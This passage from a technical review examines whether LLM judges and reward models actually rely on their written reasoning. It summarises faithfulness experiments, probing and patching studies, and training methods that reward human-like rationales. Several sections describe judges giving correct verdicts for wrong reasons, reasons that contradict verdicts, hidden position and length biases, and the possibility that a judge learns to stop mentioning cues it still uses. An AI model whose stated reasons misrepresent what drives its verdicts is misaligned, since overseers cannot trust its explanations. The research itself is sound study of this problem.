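Under Proof-Before-Preference, the judge calls nearly everything a tie, which was the right verdict for most of these pairs. A high tie rate does little by itself to keep verdicts stable. Under the four-criteria prompt, each of the five judges called at least 710 ties without labels but no more than 215 once the true labels appeared, whereas the notes procedure kept its ties. Testing its usefulness would still require pairs in which one summary is better, because a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly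 stable but useless.

The experiment shows that verdicts became less sensitive to labels, but it doesn't show whether the notes determined the scores. The printed prompt still contains the document, both summaries and the labels when the judge assigns its scores. The judge is told to use only the notes, but nothing prevents it from scoring the summaries directly. To show that verdicts depend causally on the notes, an experiment would have to change the notes and keep everything else the same.

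### Editing the explanation and asking for the score again

Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, made that kind of change to judges that explain before they score. NLG stands for natural language generation. Each judge rates one machine-written text at a time. It first lists the errors it finds, quoting each faulty passage, commenting on the fault and rating its severity from 1 to 5. It then scores the whole text from 1 to 5.

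For Answer 2 in the coat example, a judge of this kind might quote "add 20 per cent to 40", comment that the answer takes the percentage of the wrong price, rate the severity as 4 and give a score of 2. The experimenter changes the severity rating from 4 to 2, or has another model rewrite the comment to sound milder, then gets a new score from the same judge. Since *x* stays fixed and only *z* changes, this directly tests whether the score causally depends on *z*.

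The judges were Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They rated news summaries from the SummEval and QAGS datasets and short stories from the HANNA dataset. The experimenters left out texts in which a judge had found no errors, because there was nothing to edit. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed when they raised the severity of every error by two points, or added a critical error. The critical error covered the entire text, had the maximum severity, and included a comment that it completely compromised the text's quality.

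| Judge | Texts | Severity number | Comment | Both | Critical error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B | SummEval summaries | 28 | 44 | 61 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | SummEval summaries | 68 | 60 | 79 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | SummEval summaries | 51 | 33 | 68 | 50 |
| Nemotron 70B | HANNA stories | 22 | 20 | 26 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | HANNA stories | 49 | 19 | 55 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | HANNA stories | 57 | 19 | 75 | 44 |

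The scores clearly depend on the explanations to some extent, since changing both the number and the comment altered up to 79 per cent of the scores. If a judge samples its scores at random, some would change without any edit, but hardly that many. The dependence is far from complete, though, since adding an error that supposedly ruins the whole story left more than half of every judge's scores unchanged.

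Some scores can stay unchanged even when the judge relies on its stated reasons. A text that already has the lowest score cannot go lower. This may be why Nemotron's story scores changed in only 26 per cent of cases when both parts of the explanation became two points harsher, but in 93 per cent when both became two points milder. A judge may also have rejected the critical error because it could see that the text was not ruined. Changes in severity are more informative because the seriousness of a fault is the judge's own assessment, so the judge cannot refute a higher rating by rereading the text.

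Neither explanation accounts for all the results for Nemotron's ratings of factual consistency on SummEval. More than 90 per cent of the summaries with the top score kept it after the errors became more severe, although the scale left plenty of room for lower scores. Among summaries that scored 4, 74 per cent stayed below 5 even when every error became two points less severe. Oddly, making all the errors one point milder lowered the score of about 10 per cent of the top-rated summaries, and making them another point milder restored it.

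Deleting all but one of the listed errors also had a modest effect, changing 32 to 37 per cent of these scores. Deletion lowered the score in some cases, usually 1 to 3 per cent but up to 18 per cent for certain judges and criteria.

Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that the judges respond more to the wording of comments than to severity numbers. This is true for most of the edits that made errors two points milder, but when edits made errors two points more severe, Gemma and Qwen changed their scores more often in response to the number than to the wording on all three datasets. Which part of an explanation affects the score more depends on the judge and on the direction of the edit.

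If a judge calls an error severe and gives a low score, an auditor would naturally infer that the score would have been higher had the judge thought the error minor. These experiments test that inference directly, and it is often false even though the judge wrote the explanation before giving the score.

### Evidence from inside the model

Other researchers have examined the computation that produces the verdict. A language model computes each hidden state in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can test whether a hidden state contains some fact by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from the state. Testing whether that part of the computation affects the verdict requires altering the state and checking whether the output changes.

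*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied open-weight judges that compare two answers. It used LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part consists of pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. On those pairs, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with the human labels 45.6 per cent of the time on average, with the effect of answer order cancelled out. Probes on the same judges' hidden states reached 84.6 per cent.

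Part of the probes' success comes from length, because choosing the shorter answer agrees with 79.9 per cent of the labels. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6 per cent, against 50.7 per cent when trained on shuffled labels. A judge can therefore contain information about which answer people prefer and still choose the other one.

Mukherjee and Sitaram used activation patching on 41 judges to find where the verdict forms. They ran a judge on a pair of answers, ran it again with the answers in the opposite order, and copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other. If the verdict flipped, the state at that layer already contained enough information to determine it. For the median judge, the verdict first flipped about 58 per cent of the way through the layers. The verdict became readable from the hidden state only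 at about 91 per cent. The 58 per cent figure is rough because the researchers tried ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

Researchers also traced some of the judges' biases to specific parts of the model. Disabling a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, reduced the preference for answers in a certain position by 33 to 54 per cent, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3 per cent. Removing a single length-related component of the hidden state eliminated the preference for longer answers. A written explanation that mentioned only accuracy and clarity would omit these influences.

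But these judges wrote no explanation, so the experiment tests none of the five properties of a trace. The researchers read the verdict from the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens. The experiment does show that the direct path from *x* to the verdict can produce a complete verdict, biases included, without written reasoning. The same components presumably still operate when a judge reasons first, but they might then respond mainly to the trace. An appendix lists about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", apparently the share of verdicts fixed before the chain of thought, but it gives no method, so the figure can't settle whether the verdict depends on the trace.

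*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B as judges that wrote brief reasoning, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, and then a one-token verdict. Swapping the order of the two answers changed which one the judge preferred in 31 to 50 per cent of 534 JudgeBench pairs. The judges gave identical verdicts when they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

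Probes on the judge's hidden state just before its first verdict predicted whether that verdict would flip when the two answers were shown in the other order. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe assigns a higher risk to a pair that flips than to one that doesn't, was between 0.621 and 0.850, where guessing gives 0.5. A combination of stated confidence, verdict probabilities, answer lengths and the judge's initial choice scored between 0.508 and 0.776. The probes also worked on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench without further training.

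The combination of other predictors included nothing from the text of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the judge contains information that predicts flips but is missing from its written reasoning. Hesitant or one-sided wording might have predicted the flips just as well. By the time of the verdict, the hidden state also reflects the reasoning the judge has just written, so the probe may be detecting that reasoning indirectly. Shaik and colleagues accordingly claim only that the information is present, not that the judge uses it.

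Swapping the order of the answers can flip the verdict, but this design can't show whether the reasoning caused the flip. The judge writes new reasoning after the swap, so the new order may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the verdict, or it may have changed the verdict directly. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could swap the answers but keep the original reasoning, updating only its references to the answers, and then ask for a verdict.

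Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found a gap between what a judge can recognise and what it decides. The judges checked factual claims against evidence and could label the evidence as "supports", "refutes", "conflicts" or "insufficient". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, but the benchmark's answer was "conflicts".

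The panel made this kind of error on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence (18.7 per cent), and four other judges made it on 21.3 to 48.0 per cent. The prompt described the "conflicting" option in detail, gave three examples of it and told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side. These rates depend on the benchmark's labels, which Xu could not confirm independently.

Xu then asked judges, in a new conversation, whether the evidence was seriously two-sided. Two judges met the conditions set in advance for a valid test. They recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way, and reported a conflict in fewer than 12 per cent of the claims where they had correctly taken a side. Most of these errors therefore did not come from an inability to see the conflict.

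The test shows that a sound reason was available to the judge and did not determine the verdict. It does not show that the judge wrote down the conflict and then ignored it, because the question came in a separate conversation. Work by Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, which Xu cites, comes closer to showing this in a general task. Larger models could write that a fact might have changed over time without this affecting their prediction.

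### Why better verdicts do not identify the operative reasons

Judges that reason before they decide often do better. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), they were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. They were also more consistent when the experimenters introduced biasing information, at about 91 per cent compared with 85 per cent. Lee and colleagues also found that reasoning helped reward models on mathematics and on pairs with misleading style, but Mikhailov and colleagues found little or no average benefit from written reasons.

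A trace that never affected the verdict could not produce such gains, so written reasoning is probably not just an afterthought in hard comparisons.

The gains do not show which part of the trace was responsible. Comparing a judge that reasons with one that doesn't measures the effect of having a trace at all, *S*(*x*, *z*) − *S*(*x*, ∅), where ∅ is an empty trace. The swap test measures the effect of a stated reason, *S*(*x*, *z*′) − *S*(*x*, *z*), where *z*′ changes only that reason. The first effect can be large while the second is zero. Suppose a judge of the coat problem writes: "40 divided by 0.8 is 50, as Answer 1 says. Answer 1 also has the friendlier tone, and tone matters most here, so Answer 1 is better." Without the trace, the headings in Answer 2 might have misled the judge, but with the correct figure written down, it picks the right answer. If an experimenter rewrites the trace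 to praise the tone of Answer 2 instead, the verdict may well stay the same, because the judge relied on the calculation rather than the reason it gave.

A judge can also produce its verdict early in the trace. If it writes in the first sentence that Answer 2 looks stronger, the final verdict may just repeat that judgment, and the comments in between may only justify it. The verdict would then depend causally on the trace, since changing the first sentence would change the outcome, but the detailed reasons would have no influence. Lanham and colleagues' truncation tests suggest that something similar is common on school science questions.

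A judge that reasons can also be more consistent on average even if its trace rarely matters. Suppose it is consistent in 91 of 100 bias tests, while a judge that doesn't reason is consistent in 85 of the same tests. Reasoning must have changed the result of at least six tests. It may have changed more, if some improvements and failures cancelled out, but it may also have made no difference in the other 94. An auditor who reads one trace cannot tell from these figures whether that trace changed the result.

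## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and training on the reasons

Developers commonly train a generative reward model on its verdicts alone. An evaluation gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares evaluations of the same input and credits or penalises every token in an evaluation equally. If six of eight evaluations reach the right verdict, GRPO makes all the text in those six more probable, including any bad reasons.

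### Why a two-way label is easy to get right

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that rewarding only the outcome works well in mathematics but badly for judges. Invalid reasoning seldom leads to the correct answer to a mathematics problem, which has many possible answers, but it can often lead to the correct verdict on two responses, because only two verdicts are possible.

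Suppose a model reasons soundly on half its tasks and guesses on the rest. If a guess at a mathematics problem succeeds once in 100 times, about 1 per cent of the model's correct answers come from guessing. If the task is to choose between two responses, a guess succeeds half the time, so a third of the correct verdicts come from guessing. Developers who train models on mathematics often remove multiple-choice questions or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer, but they can't do that with a comparison.

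The researchers measured the problem using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared responses and wrote down their reasons. They counted the critique behind a correct verdict as flawed if the judge's main arguments overlapped too little with the annotators' arguments. The critique was flawed in 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44 per cent of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a generative reward model. On a set of mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

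In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge rates both as factually correct and ranks the first higher for its structure. The annotator also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

These percentages are rough because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the comparing. The researchers tested it on 49 critiques they had marked correct or incorrect themselves. Its verdicts matched theirs on 45 when it compared each critique's main arguments with the annotators', but on only 36 when it assessed the critiques without any human reasons.

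### Measuring agreement with human reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called Rationale Consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that a judge also gives. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. They used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments into separate, specific points and remove duplicates and vague remarks. They kept comparisons with three to seven points, which had an average of 4.37 points each.

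GPT-5 was told to keep only faults and to ignore comments that contradicted each other, so the checklist is an edited version of the annotators' comments. In the coat example, a judge that praises Answer 1 for being brief gets no credit unless the checklist criticises Answer 2 for being long.

The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In a procedure called MetaJudge, another language model compares the judge's reasons with the checklist. It gives each pair of human point *i* and judge's reason *j* a score *s*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the one-to-one matching π with the highest total. Rationale Consistency (RC) is that total divided by the number of human points |*R*ₕ|, averaged over *N* comparisons:

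$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|R_h^{(k)}|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}^{(k)}$$

Each reason can match only one point, so a broad remark such as "Answer 2 has several problems" can't get credit for a whole checklist. The measure is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalize a reason that no annotator gave, though that reason still takes up one of the judge's five places.

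One comparison concerns advertisements for a product called Tips. The user wanted the idea "play your game in advance" and set a limit of 100, which the annotators read as 100 characters. The annotators preferred Response B, as did OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

| Annotators' point | Given by o3 | Given by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Response A leaves out the name "Tips" | yes | no |
| Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | no | no |
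| Response A exceeds 100 characters | yes | no |
| Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | yes | no |

The two models get the same score for their verdict, but o3 scores 3/4 for its reasons and o3-mini scores 0/4. o3-mini wrote that Response B labels its advertisements "Under 100 Characters" and that Response A mentions no limit, but it never compared the actual lengths. In its other reasons, it praised emoji and clear labels.

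Across 19 models, accuracy and Rationale Consistency generally rose together, but there were exceptions. For example, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3 but scored almost 50 per cent lower on Rationale Consistency. The best models reached only about 0.4 on this measure. It is hard to say how low that is without knowing how well one annotator's reasons would match another's.

The scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching. That makes the measure reproducible, but both models could accept the same poor matches. In one example, annotators criticised an answer about a code-conversion tool for disabling every import instead of only the unwanted ones. The paper counts this criticism as matched by a complaint that the answer didn't mention that imports might need to be adjusted by hand.

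Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually describes a model that behaves well during training to protect different goals of its own. Their experiments don't test for strategic deception, and o3-mini's vague reasons are not evidence of it.

### What training on verdicts does to the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges from two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model in two otherwise identical ways, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also depended on how well the model's reasons matched the checklist. They then measured Rationale Consistency on the HelpSteer3 comparisons and on 207 creative-writing comparisons from a different group of annotators.

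| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Trained on verdicts | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Training on verdicts made the judge better at predicting which response the annotators preferred, but it made the judge's reasons less like theirs. Both training methods produced nearly the same verdict rewards throughout, so those rewards did not reveal that the reasons were getting worse. The combined reward produced a large improvement on HelpSteer3, the source of its training checklists. On creative writing, it mostly prevented a decline, since the final score was only 0.0141 above the starting point.

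Training also changed how specific the judge's reasons were. Before training, 93.6 per cent of them cited specific evidence from the responses. This fell to 45.4 per cent after training on verdicts and rose to 98.7 per cent with the combined reward. The judge trained on verdicts often replaced specific evidence with professional-sounding complaints that didn't locate the problem, such as "the code has a logical error", or with general remarks that one response was more detailed.

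The share of reasons that concerned only style rose from 3.8 to 26.2 per cent under verdict training, compared with 3.0 per cent under the combined reward. The share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 per cent under verdict training, but fell almost to zero under the combined reward. That fall is partly a direct result of the training method, because the judge learns to match lists of faults and praise does little to increase its reward.

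Training on reasons also improved the verdicts. The 30-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 84.9 to 87.1 per cent on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 per cent on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons that require difficult reasoning or specialist knowledge. The smaller judge gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench.

The researchers then used the two larger judges as reward models to train a language model. On the creative-writing part of the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2, the language model scored 41.1 per cent before this training, 62.0 per cent after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69.1 per cent after training with the other judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 19.1 per cent with the verdict-only judge and 21.2 per cent with the other, with overlapping confidence intervals.

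### Why the reward multiplies the two terms

The combined reward is the verdict reward multiplied by a score for the reasons. That score is average precision, which gives more credit when matched reasons come early in the list. For each matched reason, the calculation finds the share of reasons up to and including that one that matched. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human points. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it gets (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16.

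A weighted sum may seem a natural alternative:

$$R_{\text{product}} = R_{\text{reasons}}\times R_{\text{verdict}}, \qquad R_{\text{sum}} = \lambda R_{\text{reasons}} + (1-\lambda)R_{\text{verdict}}$$

Suppose one evaluation of the coat problem reaches the right verdict and scores 0.3 for its reasons, while another reaches the wrong verdict and scores 0.6. With λ = 0.8, the sum gives them 0.44 and 0.48, so the evaluation with the wrong verdict gets the higher reward. The product gives them 0.3 and 0.

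Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the resulting judges. The table shows, in per cent, the judges' average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench and how often their reasons contradicted their verdict. A dash means the researchers gave no figure for that combination.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Reasons contradict the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 80.3 | – |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.8 | 85.5 | 16.5 |
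| Product | 84.6 | 0.9 |
| Reasons only | – | 7.8 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the sum. But its judge often gave reasons favoring one response and then chose the other. In those cases, some other influence must have outweighed the stated reasons, probably the direct path from *x*.

The sum may encourage this behaviour because it gives a reward of 0.2 for a correct verdict no matter what text comes before it. If the judge has written a poor case for Answer 2 but can predict from *x* that annotators prefer Answer 1, it gets a higher reward by choosing Answer 1 despite its own argument. Under the product, a correct verdict after entirely unmatched reasons receives no reward, so that incentive is much weaker. Training on reasons alone may have produced fewer contradictions than the sum because it gave the judge no incentive to override its reasons, though it also gave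 no incentive to make the verdict follow them.

### Extending a small supply of human reasons

RM-NLHF, developed by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses a milder reward. A wrong verdict gets 0 and a correct one gets 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main arguments overlap enough with the annotators'. The overlap is an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, so listing every conceivable fault doesn't help. A correct verdict with useless reasons still gets 1, whereas under the product it would get 0.

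Wrong verdicts never receive the bonus. In the researchers' tests, the critiques behind wrong verdicts were almost always flawed too. This is partly expected, because a critique that favors the wrong response will seldom make the same main arguments as an annotator who preferred the other one.

Most preference data lack human reasons, so Wang, Wang and colleagues train a second model, MetaRM, on the examples that have them. MetaRM reads the input and the judge's critique and predicts the reward, and these predictions supply the bonus for the remaining data. The researchers keep updating MetaRM during training because the judge's critiques change, and a fixed version became less accurate. Leaving out the bonus only where human reasons were missing gave worse results than using no bonus at all.

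They report that a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8 per cent over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6 per cent without it. But the seven scores listed for the full method average 63.4 per cent, so the gain is apparently 1.9 points, not 3.2. In a separate experiment, they trained one language model with this judge and another with a verdict-only judge. The first model's answers won 52.3 per cent of comparisons on Arena Hard v2, while the second model's won 39.4 per cent, averaged over four LLM judges.

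Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that reducing human reasons to a single number discards useful detail. Their method trains one auxiliary model to write a list of key points for each comparison and another to check the judge's critique against the list. The second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If *m*, *u* and *e* are the numbers of points with these labels, the score for the reasons is

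$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique that matches two of four points and omits the other two scores 4/6 = 0.67. If it includes the other two but gets them wrong, it scores 4/8 = 0.50. Only correct verdicts receive this bonus, as in RM-NLHF.

EnGRICH also uses the labels when every sampled verdict for a comparison is wrong. All the rewards are then 0, so GRPO gets no training signal. EnGRICH picks one of the failed evaluations and has the judge revise it, supplying the key points and labels but not the correct verdict. If the revised verdict is right, the new evaluation replaces the old one. The key points may still reveal the correct verdict, since a list of serious faults in Answer 2 strongly suggests that Answer 1 is better.

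Li and colleagues also trained judges with the earlier methods. Their data consisted of 12,000 comparisons with human reasons and 48,000 without. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale Consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

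Neither earlier method clearly beat training on verdicts alone. The test was uneven for Rationale Consistency, which could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human reasons, while RM-NLHF could use all 60,000. The benefit of training on reasons therefore seems to depend heavily on the method, the model and the data, and the large gains in the original papers may not carry over to other settings.

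Removing the bonus for reasons from EnGRICH lowered the Gemma judge's average accuracy from 70.3 to 68.2 per cent and raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1 to 25.8 per cent. Rewarding the reasons therefore contributed to accuracy here, but the method's other parts accounted for some of its lead.

### Judging whether an argument supports its verdict

A valid argument may differ from anything the annotators wrote. In the coat example, a judge could reject Answer 2 by taking 20 per cent off 48 euros and getting 38.40 instead of 40, which proves the answer wrong without mentioning the wrong base. A method that rewards agreement with the annotators might give this argument little credit.

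In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore score three qualities of the judge's reasoning without a reference explanation. Their method, DeCert, still needs a correct verdict for each training example.

To score soundness, language models split the judge's reasoning into claims, then check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it relies on. To score coverage, another model lists up to six important issues without seeing the judge's reasoning, and DeCert measures how many of those issues are addressed by the sound claims.

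The third score, decision support, measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. DeCert gives each criterion a fixed weight. For science and technology, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. DeCert then gives every criterion the reasoning leaves open the worst possible result for the chosen answer. The score is (1 + *B*)/2, where *B* is the chosen answer's weighted advantage in that worst case.

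Suppose the judge chooses Answer 1 for the coat problem but shows only that it is better on correctness. In the worst case, Answer 2 wins on everything else, so *B* = 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score is 0.40. If the judge also shows that the answers are equal on instructions and that Answer 1 is clearer, then *B* = 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.35 and the score is 0.675, so the verdict holds even if Answer 2 is more complete. The fixed weights can be a poor guide, though, because most people would consider a wrong price decisive by itself.

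DeCert combines the three scores to rank eight sampled evaluations of each comparison. Evaluations with correct verdicts always rank above those with incorrect ones. When all eight verdicts are correct, the method pairs the best-argued evaluation with the worst-argued, provided their scores differ enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs came from such cases. Instead of GRPO, the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other.

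A Qwen3-8B judge trained with DeCert scored 76.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 52.0 per cent on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5 and 48.3 per cent when trained on verdicts from the same data. The JudgeBench figures count a verdict only if it is correct in both answer orders. Sun and colleagues also scored reasons against the HelpSteer3 checklists. Average precision was 0.2059 before training, 0.2212 after training without the pairs in which every verdict was correct, and 0.2624 after training with them. DeCert had never used the annotators' reasons, so good arguments and human arguments evidently overlap somewhat.

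The researchers also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about it. The Llama 3.1 8B judge updated its assessment of the edited point in 64.5 per cent of cases before training and 88.9 per cent afterwards. It kept claims that the edit had made false in 34.0 per cent of cases before training and 11.1 per cent afterwards.

### Why better reasons may still not be faithful

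The editing test changes the input *x* and observes the reasons *z*, so it shows that the reasons respond to the input but not whether they affect the verdict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the reasons reflect how the model reached its decision.

Rewarding a judge for matching human reasons also doesn't ensure that its written reasons determine its verdict. Suppose one judge chooses Answer 1 because of what it has written about the wrong base, while another recognises the annotators' favourite from *x* and separately predicts their reasons. If the two write the same text, every reward described above scores them equally, because it depends only on the input, the written reasons, the verdict and the human data.

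A low agreement score doesn't imply unfaithfulness either. o3-mini may have chosen Response B because of its labels and emoji. If so, o3-mini's list of reasons accurately described a poor method, and was perhaps more faithful than o3's list, even though it matched none of the annotators' points.

This also makes the decline under verdict training harder to interpret. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute it to judges giving up careful checking and relying on superficial cues. If so, the judges' vaguer reasons might accurately describe how they now decide. Rewarding human-like reasons could then bring back the checking, or it could teach a judge to stop mentioning the cues while still using them, and either outcome would raise Rationale Consistency.

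The gains in accuracy make the second outcome less likely as a complete explanation, because they show that training changed the verdicts as well as the wording. But they don't show that the written reasons caused the verdicts to change. Human reasons contain much more information than a two-way label, so a model that learns to write "takes the percentage of the wrong price" may also become better at recognising that error directly in *x*. It could then reach a better verdict even with the trace removed.

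Editing the reasons both before and after training would help distinguish these explanations. Terentowicz and colleagues made such edits with untrained judges. If training made the verdict rely more on the reasons, reversing a decisive reason should change the verdict more often after training than before, at least when the reversal isn't obviously false. A reward for causal importance would target that effect directly, since it increases with how much the output changes when the trace is changed.

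## Scalar reward models that read a written critique

In a hybrid reward model, a scalar head produces the score, so developers must either train the scoring and the writing separately or find a way to connect them. The three designs before LatentRM did not use the scalar reward to judge the model's critique.

### Critiques from a separate model

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) use an existing chat model to read the prompt and one answer and write a short critique. They append the critique to the answer and train a scalar reward model on the combined text. The loss is Bradley–Terry with a margin, which pushes the two rewards further apart when the annotator recorded a stronger preference. The same chat model writes the critiques when the reward model is in use. Training updates only the reward model, not the chat model that writes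 the critiques.

They trained scorers on 5,000 comparisons with critiques from six chat models, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows the scorers' percentage accuracy on the reasoning pairs with critiques from three of the six models.

| Scorer's starting model | No critiques | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Command R+ | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
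| LLaMA2-7B | 54.5 | 43.1 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Command 35B, base version | 71.8 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 85.3 |
| Command R 35B | 90.3 | 74.5 | 72.8 | 87.1 |

A scorer that used only *x* would do about equally well whoever wrote the critiques. In the first row, the choice of writer changes accuracy by 32 points, so the critiques clearly affected the scores. They also affected the scores in the last row, where critiques from each of the six writers made the scorer worse. Its developers had already trained that scorer, Command R, on a large amount of preference data, and the critiques seem mostly to have interfered with its scoring.

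Good critiques can replace a lot of preference data. With GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, 5,000 comparisons gave better results than 200,000 without critiques. The paper bases its claim that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary comparisons on this result. With Command R+'s critiques, the advantage had largely disappeared by 200,000 comparisons.

Ye and colleagues also asked Command R+ to score the answers from 0 to 10. It ranked 6.7 per cent of the reasoning pairs correctly without a critique and 36.9 per cent after writing one. Ties count as errors, and random guessing would get 50 per cent right, so it presumably gave both answers the same score in many pairs. Scorers that read its critiques did much better, although the 35B base model reached 71.8 per cent without critiques.

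### CLoud

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained one model to do both jobs. Their design, CLoud, no longer needs a second model once training is over. Llama-3.1-405B supplies the training data by choosing the better of two answers and writing a critique of each. Training then has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a smaller language model to reproduce the 405B model's critiques.
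2. The fine-tuned model writes one new critique of every answer, and these replace the originals.
3. The researchers add a scalar head and train the whole model on a combined loss.

If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the new critiques of the better and the worse answer, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the prompt with each answer, the combined loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}} \;-\; \lambda\,\bigl[\log p(z_1\mid x_1)+\log p(z_2\mid x_2)\bigr]$$

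The first term is the Bradley–Terry penalty on the scalar rewards. The second, weighted by λ, makes the stored critiques more probable. It doesn't include the scalar rewards, so a critique counts the same whether it led to the right ranking or the wrong one.

The first term, the ranking penalty, still affects the writing indirectly. Both heads share a network, so reducing the penalty also slightly changes the next critiques the network writes. But the penalty only improves how the network reads existing critiques and doesn't train it to write ones that would lead to a better ranking.

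CLoud models built on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B beat ordinary scalar models on RewardBench by 4.65 and 5.84 points. When the researchers used them to pick the best of 16 answers, the win rate on the chat benchmark ArenaHard rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points.

One of the paper's examples shows that a critique may explain little about the score. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The preferred answer correctly gives −2, and the other makes a sign error and gives −1. The 8B model's critique of the wrong answer states that −1 is the only valid solution and that more explanation is needed. Its critique of the right answer includes the objection that some readers may not be familiar with negative numbers. Neither critique mentions the sign error, yet the right answer gets the higher scalar reward, 0.0027 versus −0.0149.

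The scorer may have detected the error directly in *x*. It may also have reacted to tone, since the critique describes the wrong answer as a good start whose result should be checked. Or the ranking may be due to chance, because with these rewards the right answer has only a 50.4 per cent chance of being preferred under Bradley–Terry. Swapping the two critiques would help distinguish the first two possibilities.

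Ankner and colleagues also tried having the model write up to 16 critiques of the same answer and averaging the resulting rewards. On RewardBench, this helped only with reasoning, by at most 0.70 points for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 70B. Within the reasoning pairs, the 8B model gained consistently only where the answers were one or two sentences long. With longer answers, accuracy fell once the model wrote more than eight critiques. Averaging did not improve the choice among 16 answers on ArenaHard.

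A small gain from averaging has at least two explanations. The reward may hardly change from one critique to the next, or it may change while the critiques repeat the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. The spread of the 16 rewards would distinguish these cases. Since *x* stays the same and only *z* varies, the spread is also an easy-to-compute measure of how much the critique causally affects the reward, though it doesn't identify which part of the critique matters.

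### Critiques the model writes and filters itself

CLoud needs a much stronger model to write its first critiques, so it doesn't help a developer whose model is the strongest available. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence with Critic-RM, described in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. The starting language model writes several critiques of each answer and includes a score from 1 to 10 in the text of each critique. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then either merges the remaining critiques into summaries or grades them and keeps the best.

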